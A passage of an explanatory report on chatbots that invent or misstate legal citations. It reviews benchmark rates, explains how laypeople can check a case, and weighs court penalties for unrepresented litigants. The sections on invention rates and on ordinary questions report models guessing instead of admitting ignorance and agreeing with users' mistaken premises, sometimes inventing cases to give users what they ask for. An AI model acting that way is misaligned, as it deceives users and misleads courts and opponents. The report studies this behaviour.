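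An error is harder still to detect when the case is real but the filer misdescribes its ruling. In the same study's example, a lawyer in Pennsylvania relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation claim must spell out, but the decision doesn't discuss it. A person has to read and understand the case to find this error.

Outdated law is the hardest error to spot, because the filer's description of the law was once correct. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives an example from Thailand. A woman died with no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected her claim in 2014 because the statute didn't list siblings, but a 2015 amendment added them. A chatbot that relied on the old text would wrongly tell a sister today that she had no claim, and nothing in the 2014 decision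 would reveal the mistake. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers checked cite law that has since changed.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models cite law from the wrong jurisdiction. A Massachusetts ruling on unpaid rent may be real, current and accurately described, but it doesn't bind a judge in another state.

### What a search tool fixes

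A chatbot with a search tool searches the web or a database of cases and adds the results to the text the model uses to write its answer. The model can then copy a case's name, volume and page from a real document, so the case it cites nearly always exists.

The other errors can still occur with this process, because the model has to choose a relevant decision, summarise it and quote it accurately. A database may also contain both an overruled decision and the one that overruled it, without linking them.

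In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues put 500 questions from Thai court decisions to 33 models. With a search tool, each of the 13 commercial models almost never cited a section of a statute that didn't exist. Some small open models never used the tool, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, still invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

The commercial models were much worse at finding the right law. On a scale where 1 means a model's citations perfectly match the court's, they scored between 0.46 and 0.66 with the search tool, and between 0.86 and 0.92 when the researchers gave them the sections the court had used. Even with those sections, between 8% and 28% of their answers didn't reach the court's verdict.

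Products built for lawyers showed a similar weakness earlier. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that leading legal AI systems produced false citations in 17% to 33% of responses, according to *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*. Those systems have since changed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### How often models invent cases

The early figures for general chatbots are even more out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that Dahl and colleagues asked models about federal court cases in 2024 and found that from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of the answers were false.

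The test closest to Ana's situation is from December 2025. In *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Benjamin Murphy had five OpenAI models write 1,500 complaints for imaginary people without lawyers in Massachusetts. Some were tenants whose landlords had disturbed them, some were parents seeking to change a custody order, and the rest had been injured. Each request included a short account of events in a layperson's words.

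GPT-5.1, then one of OpenAI's newest models, invented 5.6% of the cases it cited, and the worst model invented more than 30%. Murphy looked the cases up on CourtListener, which lacks some real decisions, so the true rates may be a little lower.

*Who Checks the Citations?* reports a similar figure for GPT-5.1 from a separate test. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting requests, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, to eight successive models offered to ChatGPT's free users. Around 25% of the citations were fake in the GPT-3.5 era. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

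Newer models also put more citations in each document, and the chance that at least one is fake rises with the number of citations. If each citation independently has a 5.6% chance of being fake, a document with three has a 16% chance of containing at least one fake, and a document with ten has a 44% chance.

Both tests appear to have used the models without web search, and GPT-5.1 is now a year old. The best current models do far better in the Thai study, even from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The weakest open model invented 53% of the sections it cited.

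The same may not hold for American case law. A statute book is a limited set of numbered sections, while courts produce a vast number of decisions, most of which people rarely mention again. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked what older models had written about Japanese law and marked 66.9% of the references to precedents as false, compared with 14.8% of the references to statutes. The best models are also expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $1.74 per question in the Thai test when it could search, so people using a free chatbot may well get something weaker.

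Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested American cases in *LegalCiteBench*, though mostly with models from 2025. They turned 1,000 court opinions into research questions and asked 21 models, without search, to name the authorities the court had cited. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A real and relevant case earned nothing if the court hadn't cited it, so the low score doesn't mean the other citations were fake. More worryingly, when they did badly, 20 of the 21 models still named specific cases more than 94% of the time and rarely admitted that they couldn't answer. But they had been instructed to list cases directly, which probably discouraged such admissions.

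Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a more general measure of guessing. It asks models short factual questions in six fields, including law, gives them no search tool, and tells them to answer only if they are confident. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the guessing rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right, which also include partly right answers and admissions of ignorance. A model that got 70 of 100 questions right and had a guessing rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong answers.

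In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both were set to maximum effort, which lets a model work longest on an answer. The lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. But Google at first offered both models only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

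These rates show that some of the most capable models still guess more often than not when they don't have the answer. The rates combine all six fields and come from quiz questions, so they don't measure how often a model would put a fake case in a tenant's court papers.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how accurately the latest models cite American cases with search switched on, which is what a judge would most need to know. Stanford professor Daniel Ho told Stanford HAI, for *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026), that "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform. A paper he co-wrote suggests that researchers with small budgets should focus their tests on subjects people are most likely to ask a consumer chatbot about, such as bankruptcy and child custody.

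### Why ordinary questions get worse answers

Lou and Shin argue that even good legal tests overstate how well chatbots serve people like Ana. In most tests, someone with legal training has already picked out the relevant facts, put them in order and identified the legal question. Lou and Shin consider this a large part of a lawyer's skill, and a person without a lawyer has to manage without it.

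Ana's message to the chatbot might begin with her landlord's rudeness, reach the broken boiler in the tenth sentence and never mention that she complained only by phone. In some states a tenant must give written notice before withholding rent, so the missing fact, which a lawyer would ask about, could decide her case. In research that Lou and Shin cite, models given incomplete requests silently assumed the missing details 41.1% of the time. Another study they cite found that training models to reason made them an average of 24% worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. Neither study was specifically about law.

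The order of the facts matters too. Earlier research found that models use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle, where the boiler appears.

Lou and Shin also tested three small, older OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They added typing errors to as many as every second word, or surrounded the questions with up to 60 sentences about beautiful scenery, and the models generally became less accurate. The experiment is only suggestive, since few people type that badly, and it didn't measure invented cases. The evidence that lay questions produce more fake citations is therefore indirect, though the explanation is plausible.

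Leading questions probably do more damage. Ana asked for decisions excusing tenants from rent, which assumed that such decisions existed in her state. If there were only two, a chatbot that tends to give users what they ask for may invent a third. Schwartz asked ChatGPT a similar leading question in *Mata*. Ana would have done better to ask whether a tenant in her state can withhold rent over repairs and what she has to do first, because that question doesn't assume a favourable answer.

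Models tend to agree with their users, so a user's mistaken belief about the law can shape everything the model says afterwards. Lou and Shin think this is the most worrying outcome and probably the most common, but they don't measure it. The resulting answer can be hard for a layperson to doubt. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of models on Islamic law, found that many answers were nearly right but contained errors a non-expert would struggle to spot.

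When Chen and colleagues instructed the models to flag uncertainty, they invented somewhat fewer citations but found no more correct ones than before. Even so, Ana would have been much better off with two real cases and a statement that the chatbot couldn't find a third.

### Checking one citation

Suppose a chatbot gives someone the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", which *Who Checks the Citations?* uses as an example of a fake. "F.2d" means the Federal Reporter's second series, the relevant passage should be on pages 352 and 353, and the court should be the Second Circuit.

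The person types "995 F.2d 348" into CourtListener, or into Google Scholar with the case law option selected. The decision there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, not the case named in the draft. The numbers might contain a typing error, so the person then searches for the name with the court and the year. If no decision fits, the citation should come out of the draft. This takes about five minutes and requires no legal training beyond knowing what the numbers mean. But someone who checked only that the numbers led to a real case would have missed the error.

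Nobody appears to have timed laypeople at this work, so the times in the table are rough estimates for a careful beginner checking one case.

| Question | What to do | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Search for the volume and page, then compare the name, court and year | 5 minutes | Reading a citation |
| What if nothing comes up? | Try a second database, then ask a law librarian | 15 minutes to half a day | Knowing that free databases have gaps |
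| Is the quotation real? | Open the decision and search for a few unusual words from the quotation | 5 minutes | Ordinary computer use |
| Did the court decide what the draft claims? | Read the decision and separate the ruling from the parties' arguments and the judge's side remarks | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Legal reading |
| Is it still the law? | Read later decisions that cite it and check the current statute | An hour or more | Legal research |

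The main difficulty in checking whether a case exists is that a search can fail to find a real one. In the tests for *Who Checks the Citations?*, CourtListener returned no result for 132 genuine citations. A nervous beginner might therefore delete a good case. Canadians have an easier time because CanLII, a free national database, is generally complete for decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but American judges can't assume that a simple search is enough.

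Finding out what a case means is much harder. One of Murphy's models cited *Custody of Kali*, a 2003 Massachusetts decision, for a parent who wanted to change a custody order. The case exists, the name matches and the subject is custody, so it would pass the quick checks. But the court expressly declined to consider changes to an existing order. To catch the error, a parent would have to notice that passage in a long opinion and realise that it made the case useless to them.

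Errors like this may be more common than invented cases. Murphy reports that GPT-5.1 misdescribed real cases between 50% and 78% of the time, depending on the subject. He distrusts those figures because another model graded the descriptions and sometimes marked them wrong for not matching exactly enough. Even if only a fifth of the descriptions marked wrong really were wrong, GPT-5.1 would have misdescribed at least 10% of the real cases it cited, nearly twice the rate at which it invented cases.

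Free tools are weakest at catching outdated law. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, and Google Scholar lists later cases that cite it without marking the ones that overruled it. Commercial databases do mark them, but a single search can cost up to $100. Some public law libraries let visitors use these databases for free.

Ana could ask a second AI system to check the first. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested this on excerpts from legal briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors, including most of the nonexistent cases and misdescribed holdings, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Newer models are probably better. A tool like this could help Ana choose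 which case to look at first, but she would still have to decide whether each flagged passage was wrong.

### Rules that treat every error alike

Florida's new rule and Robertson's guidelines in Oklahoma cover misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. At least one judge has penalised laypeople just for misdescribing cases. In *Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan*, which Murphy describes, a magistrate judge ordered plaintiffs without a lawyer to pay $300 over a brief drafted with ChatGPT. Every case the brief cited was real, but it overstated what the courts had decided.

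Courts can reasonably ask most people, including Ana, to spend five minutes with a free database, though they should make some allowance for people who can't get online. Up to two hours of legal reading for each case is much more to ask, particularly when a beginner may still misunderstand the decision.

The best argument for treating misdescribed cases like invented ones is that they can do more harm. An opponent who looks for a nonexistent case will soon suspect a fake, but a real case that seems to support the argument might mislead a judge. *Who Checks the Citations?* calls misdescription the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case. That harm is a good reason to strike the argument, and perhaps to make the filer cover some of the opponent's costs, but a weak one for a fine, because it doesn't show that the filer was careless.

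This distinction will probably matter more as more chatbots search before they answer. Searching should make nonexistent cases rarer, and misdescribed holdings and outdated law will make up more of the remaining errors. A rule that treats all these errors alike would then increasingly penalise people without lawyers for mistakes they had little chance of finding.

Courts could instead require every filer to quote the passage they rely on beside each citation and link to the decision. Ana could do that in an afternoon. She would have to open each case, so she would discover that the third didn't exist, and the landlord's lawyer could see within minutes whether the other two supported her. Outdated law could still get through, but a lawyer with a subscription database can check for that far more easily than she can.

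## Whether penalties reduce fabricated citations

A beginner can usually find out in about five minutes whether a case exists, and judges fine people partly to encourage future litigants to check. The reasoning, which comes from economics, is that people check when the time and effort matter less to them than the expected penalty they avoid. That expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by how much checking reduces the chance of paying it.

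### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives a litigant ten citations, each with a 5% chance of being fake. The chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the litigant looks up every case, each citation's risk falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one fake falls to about 10%. Suppose also that courts notice half of the filings that contain a fake and fine the filer $1,000 for each one they notice.

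| | Nothing checked | Everything checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one fake | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 20.1% | 4.8% |
| Expected fine | $201 | $48 |

Checking saves the difference, about $153. A litigant who values the time and trouble of checking at $120 will therefore check, but one who would have to give up a day's pay to reach a distant law library, at a cost of $300, will not.

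That second decision costs the opponent more than it saves the litigant. If a fake wastes $1,000 of the opponent's money whether or not the court notices it, checking costs $300 and prevents an expected loss of about $306. The fine is too small to make this litigant check because courts catch only half the fakes. A fine of $2,000 would make up for the fakes they miss, and this litigant would then check too.

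### What changes under strict liability

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Strict liability leads people to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Negligence leads them to take the same precautions if courts set the required level of care sensibly, because meeting it is then cheaper than paying damages.

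In the example, a litigant who checks still faces an expected fine of about $48 under strict liability, because some fakes slip through. Under negligence, the same litigant faces no fine, so checking saves the full $201. A litigant whose checking costs $120 would check under either rule. One whose checking costs $180 would check only under negligence, but that is because the $1,000 fine is too low. With a $2,000 fine, this person would check under both rules.

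Careful drivers still have some accidents, and they have more of them if they drive further. In Shavell's theory, only strict liability makes people count that remaining harm when they decide how often to do something. Suppose a motion is worth $150 to a litigant. Under negligence the only cost is $120 of checking, so the litigant files it. Strict liability adds the $48 for the remaining harm, which brings the cost to $168, so the litigant doesn't file.

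Nippon would have welcomed some of that discouragement while Dela Torre was filing dozens of motions. It would not deter Ana, whose home depends on her answer. But some people have small, sound claims, and the extra $48 discourages their filings as much as pointless ones. People can also respond by citing less. Three unchecked citations have only a 14% chance of including a fake.

This assumes judges can tell which litigants checked their citations. If a judge treats any invented case as proof of carelessness, a careful litigant faces the $48 under either rule.

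### People who can't pay, and people who don't know

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) deals with people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. If a court could never collect more than $400 from a litigant, fines of $1,000 and $10,000 would both amount to $400, and checking would save the litigant about $61. If checking costs this person $120, no increase in the fine will make it worthwhile.

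Judges can penalise people who have no money by striking a filing or dismissing a case. But that threat is strongest against people with good cases, such as a tenant with a sound defence, because they have the most to lose. It would do little to deter a plaintiff with a hopeless claim, who would lose almost nothing.

Fines are weakened as a deterrent more by litigants' ignorance of how often chatbots invent cases than by their poverty. A litigant who thinks a chatbot copies its cases from a database sees no risk of a fake, so no fine, however large, gives them a reason to check. Someone who guesses that one citation in 200 is fake would expect to lose about $24 in fines by not checking. Telling either person that the true figure is one in 20 would raise the expected fine to $201 without any change in the penalty.

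Fines should work best on people who already know that chatbots invent cases, which by now probably means most lawyers and any litigant a judge has warned. For a first-time filer, a clear notice about invented cases may do more than a larger fine.

### Charlotin's database

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes how Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, built the main record of these cases. He began collecting rulings after a discussion in April 2025 about the limits of language models in law, when he realised how little data there was on invented material. By late November 2026 he had collected 2,334 rulings.

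Charlotin includes a ruling if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material AI made up. The list also has a few rulings in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries involve fabricated citations, but the list also covers invented quotations, misdescribed cases and overruled decisions.

The number of recorded court cases involving AI-fabricated citations grew quickly in 2025. In May, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. By the end of the year there were about 712, roughly 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

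People without lawyers account for most of the US entries on the list. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved unrepresented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted papers either group files, so these counts don't show that laypeople are more careless. Entries involving lawyers also grew fast, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

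The list omits fabricated citations that nobody notices and those that the filer withdraws before a judge writes about them. It covers American cases better than others because American court records are easier to obtain. It also includes cases that ended in a warning, so an entry doesn't mean that anyone was penalised.

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* supports him by comparing more than 955 American entries with some 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, a rough rate of one documented error per 41,000 cases. But most of those 40 million cases probably involved no chatbot, and many would have involved no legal argument. The rate is therefore a very poor measure of the risk in a brief that a chatbot wrote.

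### What happens to people who are caught

The database better shows what happens once a court notices fabricated citations. In a copy from late January 2026, 30 of the 50 most recent entries concerned people without lawyers. Fifteen of the 30 got a warning, and one of those also had arguments struck. Seven entries list no outcome. In one case, a judge recommended permanent dismissal. Only two of the 30 had to pay anything. One was fined $500, and the other had to pay some of the opponent's costs.

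Thirty cases is a small sample, and a few of those judges may have imposed fines later. But a wider count is also low. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found in March 2026 that at least 24 unrepresented Americans had paid or owed money for AI errors since mid-2023. When the article was published, the database held hundreds of American entries for unrepresented people.

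If one in 15 litigants who are caught pays a fine, as in the January sample, checking ten citations in the example saves about $10 in fines instead of $153. Almost nobody would spend $120 to save $10. Being caught can have other consequences. Kotchka and the Wilcoxes lost their appeals without a ruling on the merits, which probably mattered more to them than a fine would have. But that risk can only deter litigants who know about it in advance.

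Lawyers pay more often than laypeople. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries for lawyers, or 27%, and the median was $3,000. Some of those sums are the opponent's legal fees rather than fines. If fines deter anyone, lawyers should be easier to deter than laypeople, since lawyers also have a licence and a reputation to lose.

### Why the totals can't settle it

Many judges and scholars conclude from the growing number of cases that penalties have failed. Rodriguez quotes a federal court in Indiana, which wrote in 2025 that earlier sanctions "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent". UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted 367 affected federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Over the same period, judges ordered lawyers to pay tens of thousands of dollars and suspended one from practice in northern Alabama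 for three months.

The number of rulings on fabricated citations can rise even when penalties are working, because it depends on how many people file AI-assisted papers, how often those papers contain a fabricated citation, and how often somebody notices. Suppose the number of AI-assisted papers quadruples and courts become twice as good at spotting fabricated citations, while fear of penalties halves the share of papers that contain one. The number of rulings would still quadruple.

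AI use has risen, as the Bay Area complaints KQED reported on suggest. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working as summer associates at law firms said they had used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

Detection has probably risen as well, since judges now know what to look for and have tools to find it. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned a litigant about AI without establishing whether the brief contained any fabrications. Charlotin ran the brief through a checker he had built and found at least two.

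Charlotin's quarterly count began to fall after the first quarter of 2026, although UIC Law Library wrote that spring that the flood "shows no sign of receding". He logged 462 cases in the first quarter, the peak so far, then 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

Part of the fall may only reflect rulings that Charlotin has not yet found. If those quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 of its 2,334 rulings date from before 2026, but it held only about 712 at the end of December 2025. He must therefore have found well over 200 older rulings after that date, and he will presumably find more from the second half of 2026 too.

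Even if most of the fall is real, it doesn't show that penalties work. Several of the large awards against lawyers came in March 2026, just before the numbers began to drop. But judges often rule on a fake citation months after it is filed, so many of the second quarter's rulings must have concerned papers filed before those awards.

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. OpenAI's models give some reason for doubt, because their invention rate had risen again by late 2025. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, adds that newer models cite more obscure cases, which can take longer to check. Still, the newest models invented almost no statute sections in the Thai test, and more chatbots now search before they answer. Charlotin's explanation seems the most likely, though some judges may also have grown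 tired of writing about fakes and started ignoring them.

### Kimmel's second chance

In *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel* (2025), Chief Judge Jarbou warned Paul Kimmel to verify his citations. Less than three months later, she ordered him to explain dozens of new bad ones. The Volokh Conspiracy reprints her finding that even his explanation contained misleading citations.

The simple theory doesn't easily explain Kimmel's behavior. He knew about the problem and knew that this judge was reading his citations closely, and a penalty was clearly coming. He said he lacked the time to address each error, so checking dozens of citations may have been a greater burden to him than the penalty he expected, or he may not have weighed the two at all.

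Jarbou charged Kimmel $100 for each false citation and noted that a judge in eastern Michigan had charged another unrepresented litigant $200 for each. A charge per citation gives people a reason to fix every error, whereas a flat fine is the same for one fake as for 29. But Jarbou's rate is low for someone with a few fakes. In the ten-citation example, it would make checking worth only about $20. Her threat to double the rate gives Kimmel a stronger reason to check next time.

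Lawyers repeat the error too. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again, and then did. The state's supreme court sanctioned him.

Stories like these make warnings look useless because they come from a very skewed sample. If judges warn 100 people and 90 stop, only the other ten appear in a second ruling. Three of the 30 entries for unrepresented litigants in the January sample have a "(2)" after the case name, which seems to mark a second ruling in the same dispute. Two of those three litigants got another warning.

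### Rodriguez's changes to Rule 11

Rodriguez draws on a theory that a penalty's deterrent effect depends on how certain, severe and swift it is. He thinks Rule 11 does badly on all three. His article covers lawyers in federal court, where he found more than 40 instances of judges sanctioning them under the rule for invented authorities. The fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. Some judges only warned the lawyer, while one ordered a Florida lawyer to pay $85,567.75 in the other side's fees and costs over four related cases.

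Judges on the same court can disagree about whether to sanction a lawyer. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented and would have imposed sanctions like those the court had used in other recent AI cases.

This inconsistency is unfair, but it doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence. A lawyer who stands an equal chance of a $250 fine and a $7,500 fine faces an average fine of $3,875, which is a stronger deterrent than a certain fine of $1,000. Inconsistency weakens deterrence if it lowers the average fine, or if people hear mostly about the lenient cases.

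Rodriguez proposes four changes:

| Change | Expected effect on lawyers | Likely effect on people without lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance that filers must confirm each authority exists and supports the point | Removes doubt about what to check | Useful only if courts put it in plain language and hand it out |
| The same test of reasonableness when judges act on their own initiative | More penalties in the Second Circuit and other strict circuits | The same, including for honest mistakes |
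| No 21-day safe harbor for AI-invented law | A lawyer can't escape by withdrawing the paper | Removes the easiest way to correct a first mistake |
| Power to award the opponent's fees without a motion | Larger payments, and more reason to report fakes | Sums that many could never pay |

The safe harbor weakens the incentive to check citations before filing, but it gives people who have already filed fabricated ones a strong reason to withdraw them quickly. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who spends hours discovering that her opponent Hal has cited nonexistent cases. If Hal then uses the safe harbor to withdraw them, she can't recover her costs, so he has little reason to check beforehand. In the worked example, if half the people caught could withdraw for free, checking would save only about $76. Without the safe harbor, though, Hal might do better to keep quiet after filing and hope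 to avoid a penalty.

Rodriguez is probably right about lawyers, who know the risk before they file. The argument is weaker for someone who first learns from the opponent's letter that chatbots invent cases. A threat they hadn't heard of couldn't have made them check, and the safe harbor at least removes the fake citation from the case. Most proposals for graduated remedies rely on a grace period like this.

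Raising a fee award beyond what a person can pay also adds no deterrence. An order for $85,000 deters someone with $400 no more than an order for $400 would, although the larger amount matters a good deal to whoever ends up bearing the cost.

In *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024), Jessica Gunder doubted that the rule could reduce fabricated citations at all. She noted that it doesn't cover discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence, and that the safe harbor and other procedural hurdles make it harder to use. Despite those hurdles, judges outside the Second Circuit have already penalised people such as Brownfield for carelessness alone, which is more than she expected.

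Raymond Brescia, another law professor, expects sanctions to have "some deterrent effect" but thinks courts also need rules that apply before anyone files, namely judges' warnings and orders to disclose the use of AI. This approach seems more promising for laypeople, because a warning can reach them even though most have never read a sanctions ruling. Most will also probably never file another lawsuit, so a fine has little chance of changing their future conduct.

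Some rules would make people check their citations instead of threatening to penalise those who don't. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) notes Shay Elbaum's proposal that everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. In January 2026, a Montana judge similarly ordered an unrepresented man to file paper copies of every authority he cited. A fabricated decision is hard to attach, although the lawyers in *Mata* filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

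### A comparison that would measure deterrence

Rule 11 limits penalties to what deterrence requires. Nobody has measured how much that is, so judges guess. Their penalties for people without lawyers have included $100 per citation, $200 per citation and $250 for a single fake case.

To measure the effect of penalties, researchers would have to check court filings rather than rulings, because fakes that no judge or opponent noticed don't appear in rulings. They would take a random sample of filings by people without lawyers and count the citations that don't exist. They would then compare courts that had toughened their penalties with similar courts that had not. Suppose that over the same months, fakes fell from 5% of citations to 3% in the courts with tougher penalties and from 5% to 4% in the others. People in both groups had access to the same new models, so better technology would explain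 the one-point fall they shared, and the tougher penalties might explain the extra point.

Florida's rule of June 2026 offers a chance to do this, with Georgia or Alabama for comparison. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because Florida both threatened penalties and told everyone who signs a paper that the authorities cited in it must exist. Any drop in fabricated citations might come from that reminder alone.

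An experiment could separate the effect of informing people about fabricated citations from the effect of threatening them with fines. Clerks would randomly assign people who open a case without a lawyer to one of three groups. The first would get the usual leaflets. The second would also get a page explaining that chatbots invent cases and how to check that a case exists. The third would get the same leaflets and page, plus a sentence on what local judges have fined people. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the information, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the threat. If 10% of filings in the second group contained a fabricated citation, researchers would need about 1,350 filings in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 7% in the third. Federal courts get more than 40,000 cases a year that involve someone without a lawyer,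 so a trial of this size is feasible.

That would test the effect of fines on people who have never paid one. Researchers could also test whether a fine works better than a warning on people already caught, because many courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges usually impose fines while others usually give warnings. They could follow everyone caught in front of each kind of judge and check the citations in their later filings. This would include the people who stopped as well as those who, like Kimmel, carried on.

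Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina. Such reports would fill gaps in Charlotin's list and give a reliable figure for the chance of a fine once a court notices a fake citation, but they wouldn't count fakes that nobody noticed.

Any of these studies should also record who files nothing, because a notice about fines might reduce the number of invented cases partly by scaring some tenants out of filing an answer.

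## Who bears the cost of penalties and of leniency

Critics argue that equal penalties deepen an existing inequality, because a fine that a lawyer would barely notice can equal most of a tenant's monthly rent. But leniency burdens the opponent, who may be a bank or may be a parent who also has no lawyer.

### What people without lawyers have paid

The latest count still seems to be Bloomberg Government's from March 2026, which found at least 24 monetary sanctions against unrepresented Americans. Judges had imposed more than half of them since December. At least three more cases have followed. In April an Illinois court sanctioned a man more than $3,000 for citing nine nonexistent cases in an appeal brief, according to Elvis Goren's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* (2026), an article for a California law firm. Julien's $250 fine came in May, and in August the couple in *Varma* learned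 they must pay their opponents' legal fees.

That is very few compared with the roughly 40,000 federal cases a year that involve someone without a lawyer, but the penalties can be heavy for the people who receive them. The table compares five penalties with the monthly pre-tax pay of two people. One works full time on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and earns about $1,257 a month. The other is a lawyer who earns $150,000 a year, roughly the median for American lawyers, or $12,500 a month. Joseph Fawbush's *Pro Se Litigant Fined 10k for Filing AI-Generated Reply Brief* reports the Missouri fine, which dates from 2024.

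| Penalty | Minimum-wage worker | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Julien, $250 | 20% of a month's pay | 2% of a month's pay |
| Brownfield, $500 | 40% | 4% |
| Kimmel, $2,900 | 2.3 months' pay | 23% |
| Missouri litigant, $10,000 | 8 months' pay | 80% |
| Minjie Zheng, $66,129 | 53 months' pay | 5 months' pay |

Judges fine lawyers more than people who represent themselves. The median fine in Vaquill's count of lawyers' cases was $3,000, about a quarter of this lawyer's monthly pay. Brownfield's fine was a sixth of that, but it would still take a bigger share of the minimum-wage worker's monthly pay. So a smaller fine can still be harder to pay. However, nobody has published the incomes of the people who were fined, and Brownfield had paid $1,800 for his AI course.

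Judges seem to make allowances for a lack of legal training more than for the lack of a lawyer. In *Geddes v. LoanCare, LLC* (2026), a mortgage case in a California federal court, Krista Geddes, a licensed lawyer, represented herself. She attributed two invented quotations to real cases and then called them paraphrases. The judge held her to a higher standard than "ordinary pro se litigants", fined her $1,000 and told her to send the order to the state bar. He contrasted her with two laypeople in recent California cases, neither of whom had paid anything.

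### The $66,000 award

The largest sum in Charlotin's database for someone without a lawyer comes from *Zheng v. ICANN* (2025), a ruling by the federal court for central California. Minjie Zheng sued ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, and Verisign, which runs the .com registry, for refusing to register the one- and two-character web addresses he wanted.

The judge dismissed the suit in September 2025 and found that Zheng had acted in bad faith. Zheng had cited dozens of cases that the court could not find, including some he attributed to that court itself. He expressed some regret, but his later papers had the same problem, including the one in which he opposed paying Verisign's fees. In at least thirteen filings he argued that he had properly served Verisign with the lawsuit, although the judge had repeatedly rejected the argument and warned him to stop. Verisign's lawyer also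 swore that Zheng had told five other people to sue and explained that AI could help them write the papers.

Verisign asked for $212,704.20, covering 184.2 hours of work at rates from $1,021.50 to $1,714.50 an hour. The judge lowered the rates to between $900 and $1,250 and cut the hours by a quarter, which left $132,258.75. Because Zheng had no lawyer, the judge then halved that to $66,129.38.

This award is a poor guide to what a litigant might pay for a fake citation. The judge called the citations a matter of "primary concern", but Verisign's bill covered work related to five filings, mostly on the repeated arguments about service and on the fee request itself, which took 108.3 of the 184.2 hours. The judge also relied mainly on a federal statute about people who multiply proceedings in bad faith, not on Rule 11. Ana, who has one bad citation in one answer, is in no danger of a similar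 award.

The halving is easier to question. The judge thought a six-figure award would very likely exceed Zheng's means, but the order cites no evidence of his income or assets. Panas, who also had no lawyer, earned nearly $20,000 a month. The reduction left Verisign to bear another $66,129 of spending that the judge had found reasonable.

Charlotin has warned against drawing strong conclusions from such sums. He told Bloomberg Government that invented citations are often only one of many factors in a sanction, and that "many of these pro se litigants are also vexatious litigants", meaning people who persistently bring groundless suits or motions. The penalties in the 24 cases are therefore probably harsher than those faced by someone who merely trusted a chatbot. But Brownfield and Julien both apologised and still had to pay something.

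### Losing a case instead of paying a fine

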